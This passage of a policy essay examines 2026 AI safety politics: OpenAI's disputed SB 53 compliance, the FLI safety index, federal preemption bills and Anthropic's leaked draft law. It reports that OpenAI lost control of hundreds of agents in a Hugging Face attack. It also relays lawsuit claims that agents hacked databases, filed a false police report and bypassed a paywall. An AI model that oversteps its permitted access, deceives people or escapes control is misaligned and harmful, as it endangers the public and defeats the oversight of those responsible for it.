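OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, its framework required extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

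Calvin replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Whoever is right about the wording, the dispute exposes a weakness in the law, which lets a company write its own rules vaguely and explain what it meant after releasing the model.

The Midas Project's September accusation is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The company promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the safety reports for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra.

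OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just shown to be real. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, in which case its fault would be not publishing them.

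OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court found three violations, so the complaint threatened its reputation more than its finances. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

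He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Losing those profits could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that he had singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified.

Between the attack and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as a law the company had opposed, though Kwon had denied that OpenAI opposed it. The request could be both sincere and useful to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's tighter security had required "substantial engineering work". If California demanded similar security from every large developer, OpenAI's rivals would have to do similar work, which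 OpenAI had already started.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has graded AI companies since 2024. For its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the results on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

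| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
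| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, though this lowered its grade from C+ to C. The evidence ends on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

These are harsh grades for a supposed ally to give a lab. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies as a group for weakening their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The institute also added an indicator for military use, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Here a safety group drew attention to a present harm, military AI, which was Sarah Shoker's main example of what the labs' warnings leave out.

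But critics can also cite the index in support of their charge. Anthropic came first again, and a buyer may care more about the ranking than about the low grade. Companies lose marks for having no published safety framework, and the large American labs have frameworks while Mistral and DeepSeek do not. This scoring could favour established labs even if the institute only meant to reward good practice.

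One of the seven reviewers was Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode less than a year earlier, and two funders connected to Jaan Tallinn, who owns part of Anthropic, have given Encode grants. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but OpenAI could reasonably object to Revanur. Her influence on the result was probably small. If all seven reviewers had graded every area, she would have had to favour Anthropic by about 2.7 points, the difference between an A- and a D, to create the whole 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Fewer people graded each area, so her influence could have been larger, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

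The institute risked less than the Midas Project because it can grade public documents without a lab's permission, though it needs cooperation to learn more. Five of the nine companies answered its survey in 2026. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer, and it received an F.

### The letter of 16 September 2026

Four days after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The safety groups among them included Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, and so did Alex Bores and Daniel Kokotajlo.

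ARI (2026) says the labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" and asks for a law that empowers "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. It also wants compulsory, independent evaluation of advanced models, including before a company uses a model internally, and a federal law that sets a minimum states may exceed.

The labs were asking for regulation that month too. Forlini reports that Altman called for federal rules on 14 September. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* covers Amodei's proposals and Altman's reply.

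| Subject | Letter to the Senate | Anthropic's Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Government sets them by binding law | Common standards across the industry | Federal regulation |
| Outside evaluators | Compulsory and independent | Employee-like access, which Anthropic offered voluntarily | Promised to offer the same |
| State laws | Congress should let states go further | Not among his three steps | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August |
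| Pace of development | No demand | Slower, with international coordination | An international slowdown treaty that includes China |

The main disagreement is over who has the final say. The labs' voluntary offers let a company withdraw an evaluator's access or rewrite a standard, and the signatories want a law that would prevent both. The signatories also reject federal preemption of stronger state laws, while both labs had often seemed to favour a single federal law.

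However, the labs asked for more than the groups did on the pace of development. A slowdown would hurt the labs more than an audit, but a slowdown depends on China and rival companies, so a lab can support one for years without slowing down. A binding national standard needs only Congress, so the letter was the more immediate threat to the labs' freedom, even though its demands sound milder.

An accelerationist would also object to parts of this proposal. Compulsory examination before release could become a licensing requirement. The signatories also left the Senate to decide how large a developer must be before the standards apply, and whether the proposal would protect small companies depends on that decision.

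### Where the groups and the labs agree

Anthropic and the sponsors of SB 53 both supported the bill in 2025, the clearest case of safety groups campaigning for what a lab wanted.

The groups did not then act as partners of Anthropic or OpenAI. The Midas Project used SB 53 against OpenAI within six weeks of the law taking effect. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored the law, signed the September letter rejecting the principle that companies should set their own rules. Their position moved away from the labs' after the summer's incidents, as one would expect if they had accepted SB 53 because it could pass. A group taking instructions from a lab would have had little reason to abandon a law that suited the lab.

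Limits on chip exports to China are harder to assess. Anthropic supports them, as do many people in the safety movement, and they burden Chinese developers rather than Anthropic. They affect competition most directly by slowing companies such as Moonshot AI, whose cheap open models take customers from American labs. The claim that safety groups' policies benefit the frontier companies is more plausible here than for any state safety law. But national security hawks also want the limits, and Nvidia opposes them. A safety group that supports them sides with one industry against another, whatever its reasons.

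### Whether the groups spare Anthropic

Toner's paper, the restructuring campaign and the SB 53 complaints all targeted OpenAI. We would expect this if the funding theory is right, because the donors' shares are in Anthropic. But OpenAI also gave critics more to attack. It was the lab that tried to change a charity's control over a business, sent subpoenas to its opponents and lost control of hundreds of agents in July.

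The best evidence against the charge of capture is a lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had signed the September letter, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund were also plaintiffs. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of unfair competition and want a court order, not damages.

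The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and then lists four other incidents. In two of them, OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and got into an Australian health database. In the other two, Anthropic's agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The plaintiffs criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and did so at a very bad time for Anthropic, which was days from selling its shares to the public. This is only one lawsuit, though, and it can't represent the whole field.

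A handful of cases can't show whether the groups criticise Anthropic less than they should. That would take a count of their criticism by company, and neither the critics nor the groups have offered one. A researcher could make it in the following way:

1. Choose the groups and the period in advance, so that nobody can pick convenient examples.
2. Collect every press release, report, letter, legal filing and staff post that names a lab.
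3. Replace the labs' names with neutral labels, and have two people separately rate how severe each criticism is and whether it demands something costly.
4. Divide the criticism of each lab by the number of its incidents, broken promises and lobbying campaigns, taken from a list that the groups did not compile.
5. Compare groups that depend on Anthropic's shareholders with groups that don't.

The last two steps matter most. Suppose that groups with such funding criticised OpenAI 40 times over 20 incidents and Anthropic 10 times over 10. They would have criticised OpenAI twice per incident and Anthropic once, which looks like favouritism towards Anthropic. If groups without such funding showed the same ratio, funding would be a poor explanation for the difference, which might instead reflect worse incidents at OpenAI. If the groups without such funding criticised both labs equally often per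 incident, the suspicion of favouritism would be much stronger.

Even a careful count would miss criticism that people made in private, and Anthropic's friends in the movement may prefer to complain that way. The researcher could reduce this problem by concentrating on events that affected both labs. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers named both Anthropic and OpenAI for weakening their promises to pause. The reviewers also accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI of giving the public reassurances that their commercial conduct and positions on legislation contradicted, but they left out Anthropic, although it had lobbied to weaken SB 1047.

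## The federal bills of 2026 and Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety groups that had campaigned alongside the company for SB 53 a year earlier now had to take a position on its proposal. Most of their previous disputes had been with OpenAI.

By then the White House and its allies in Congress had been trying to override state AI laws for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission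 asked for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as invalid where they conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the FTC statement was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so anyone who wanted secure preemption still needed a bill.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) explains that the draft was a bargain between Obernolte, who had supported the ten-year freeze, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI. It gave developers federal duties and barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development"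 of an AI model.

Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, found that parts of the draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. The draft's main addition was federal rulemaking. Under Illinois's new law, a lab chooses and pays its own auditor, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding, and Bullock doubted that the state had the expertise to prevent this. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licences and set minimum standards for what labs publish. It was less clear about what would happen if an auditor found a lab's precautions inadequate, and the lab might not have had to act on the findings.

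Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how many state laws the courts would strike down. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that listed some of them. They included California's law on training data summaries, part of its law on marking AI-generated content, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

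Safety groups immediately attacked the draft's freeze on state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Trahan's state, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but objected that state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

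The June draft fits the framing claim better than any state bill does. It would have created federal rules about catastrophe while overriding a California law that makes labs describe their training data. But the safety groups opposed it, partly to protect laws against present harms. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community would support the draft or stay neutral if it overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk. Ethics scholars would have little reason to object to that version, because it would leave the laws they care about in force.

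### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers. Its monetary thresholds include affiliates and cover the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

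| Tier | Which developers | Duties, on top of those of lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a verifier with a federal licence |

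These thresholds would burden well-funded newcomers more than the state laws do. A lab that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would avoid the full duties in California but count as large under FRONTIER. The most demanding duty would still apply only to the biggest companies, so the bill would be a poor way to protect them. A new official in the Commerce Department could also raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper, which would keep the law from expanding to smaller firms. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

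FRONTIER would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on new findings. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Developers would not need approval before releasing a model, so this is not a licensing system. But a Secretary who misused the power could take a company's main product off the market for weeks before a judge ruled on it.

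The new preemption clause covered outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would still have replaced most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but it would have allowed state laws on children, the use of AI and general business conduct.

The safety groups' tone changed as the text changed. In *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode calls it "very much a step in the right direction", though with important problems still to fix. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A sponsor's collection of praise naturally leaves out hostile comments, but Calvin and Bullock didn't have to contribute to it.

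No frontier lab appears in that collection. In June, Anthropic had set out its own position in a document called the Advanced AI Framework. The company wrote then that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. In an essay the same month, Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block a model's release.

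### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic said the bill Politico published on 16 October put the June framework into legislative language. Like FRONTIER, it would require safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and outside evaluation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that labs would have to maintain whistleblower protections.

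| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies stopping a model | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who can stop it | The Commerce Secretary; courts review the order afterwards | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
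| Other federal agencies | Can't restrict a model on these grounds | Can't suspend a model |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence; the lab retains its own | Register and certify themselves; the lab may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Evaluator sees an imminent risk | Must tell the Secretary within 72 hours | Must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Rulemaking | Commerce sets minimum standards for frameworks and licensing rules for verifiers | Almost none |
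| State rules overridden | Risk disclosure, audits, incident reporting | The same three, and state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The two bills use nearly the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, which news reports emphasized. Both also limit the danger to similar causes, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that escapes its developer's control. They differ more in what happens once the Commerce Department believes a model is dangerous.

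Under FRONTIER, a developer has to stop running its model while it argues its case, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until the department has persuaded a judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would need a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He also objected that the department would have to show that nothing short of an order could prevent the catastrophe.

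The draft's rules on evaluators raise the problem that Bullock had seen in Illinois. Very large developers would hire and pay their own verifiers under FRONTIER too, but its licence lets the government remove a verifier that approves everything. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent, and this is the decisive difference. Bullock said that Anthropic might trust itself to choose a good auditor, and asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same. The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's own practice, since METR takes no fee for its work with Anthropic.

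Some parts of the draft were stricter than FRONTIER, and Anthropic would have had to obey them too. Bullock liked the draft's requirement that evaluators work on a continuing basis and its stronger rules on their access to information. Hashim, who edits Transformer, praised its provisions on labs' security, models that break containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

The clause on state action was the most far-reaching. As Calvin read it, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe. According to thezvi, eight states were already asking a court to forbid OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Depending on how judges interpreted it, Anthropic's clause might have ended that part of the case, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, could have been the first company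 to benefit.

### The safety groups' response

Safety advocates criticized the draft within days, and thezvi collected their comments. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called it "without any overstatement, astonishingly bad". Nate Soares, who leads the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, said the draft would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened all humanity. Calvin wrote that he had been "viscerally angry" at several points while reading it. He thought passing it would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they were under existing law.

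Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own standard, its leaked draft should not have preempted any state law. Anthropic's June framework said that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores found the draft weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, for example on internal use and on how quickly labs must report incidents. He also asked how anyone could watch the summer's incidents and still think a plan from June was enough.

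Bullock was the mildest of the group. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a bill when other labs had not. But he judged it weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency powers. He thought any new bill should go further than FRONTIER, because public opinion had moved towards safety since July.

Encode's general counsel was among the draft's fiercest critics, even though Encode had received grants from funders connected to Tallinn and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. This is strong evidence against the control claim. A group that took orders from the company or its investors could easily have kept quiet, since Congress was out of session and no member had introduced the bill.

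This evidence is limited, because a post on X requires little of its author and several of the critics speak for themselves rather than for an organisation. The public attacks came only after Politico published the text, so nobody knows whether the groups would have fought it as hard in private. It is also too early to know whether any donor will punish them for the attacks.

### Anthropic's defence

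Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics that weekend. He said congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. thezvi, who reproduced the statement, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it will settle for.

On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He pointed out that federal law already overrides state rules on nuclear safety and some medical devices. He also thought that some members of Congress would reject any bill that did not restrain regulation somewhere. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he nonetheless conceded the wording was "not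 precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new text would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. That may not satisfy Calvin, because requiring a lab to be able to shut down its model is different from letting a state court order the shutdown.

Cimino compared the procedure for blocking models to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He wanted judges to apply a meaningful standard because the government could abuse the power to block models, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are limited, while an AI catastrophe may be irreversible. He added that the workplace law lets officials obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

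Cimino defended the threshold as coming from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz complained that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered it, since the attack killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. He is only partly right, because the threshold concerns the risk of such harm, and the department could have argued that agents loose on the internet threatened something worse. As Cimino described it, the draft would also have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

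Anthropic had a legitimate reason to fear emergency powers. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from the company's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that rulemaking and emergency orders are the powers a hostile president could most easily turn against one company. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought Anthropic was more afraid of a government that could stop it at short notice than of the technology it admits is extremely dangerous.

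Fear of the president explains why Anthropic wanted a judge to make the decision, and it may explain why the draft avoided licences, since an administration could use them to shut out evaluators it disliked. But it doesn't explain the clause against state courts, because state judges don't answer to the president. A desire to keep the company's products on the market explains all three choices.

The draft therefore supports the suspicion that even a lab whose leaders share the safety groups' fears will seek rules that suit it. But the reported terms would mostly have freed every lab from outside control, which is the kind of capture most of Wei's interviewees feared. None of the terms would obviously have kept newcomers out. The draft also counts against the benefit claim as critics apply it to the groups, because Anthropic would have had little reason to leave out licensing, rulemaking and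 emergency orders if the groups' preferred rules already served it.

Calvin later put the draft on a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with its huge purchases of computing power and its weakened promise to pause. Amodei replied at length and, according to thezvi, agreed that the draft and two other items "could have been handled better". He welcomed the scrutiny and listed costly decisions Anthropic had made, such as holding back the Mythos models for months and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. He also wrote that Anthropic had "argued for a stronger version of SB53 than was ultimately passed" and was not the reason the bill was weak. If so, the company had changed its mind on several points, since in 2024 it had asked for most of the softer terms that ended up in SB 53.

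### After the November elections

The Democrats' victory made a quick deal on preemption less attractive to Trahan. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

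The revision moved the bill towards what the safety groups had demanded since June, when ARI's Carson complained that the first draft turned a floor for state rules into a ceiling. It also moved the bill away from Anthropic's offer, because a lab would take on federal duties and still have to meet stricter state ones. Anthropic's decision on whether to support the revised bill will be a better test of the company than Cimino's promise, because support would mean accepting both sets of duties.

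Technology companies still want one set of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a "harmonized national approach" and said that inconsistent state laws hurt smaller businesses most. The state frontier laws exempt nearly all small businesses, though his claim may be true of the age verification rules he mentioned. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed HB 286, will reintroduce his bill. Fiefia said at the debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but the three-year limit is in the June draft and does not appear in the sponsors' summary of FRONTIER.

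Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November. Her outline leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If a lab could take that question to court every time a state passed a law, a federal floor might give it some of the delay it had hoped to get from preemption. The original bill was still in committee, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.
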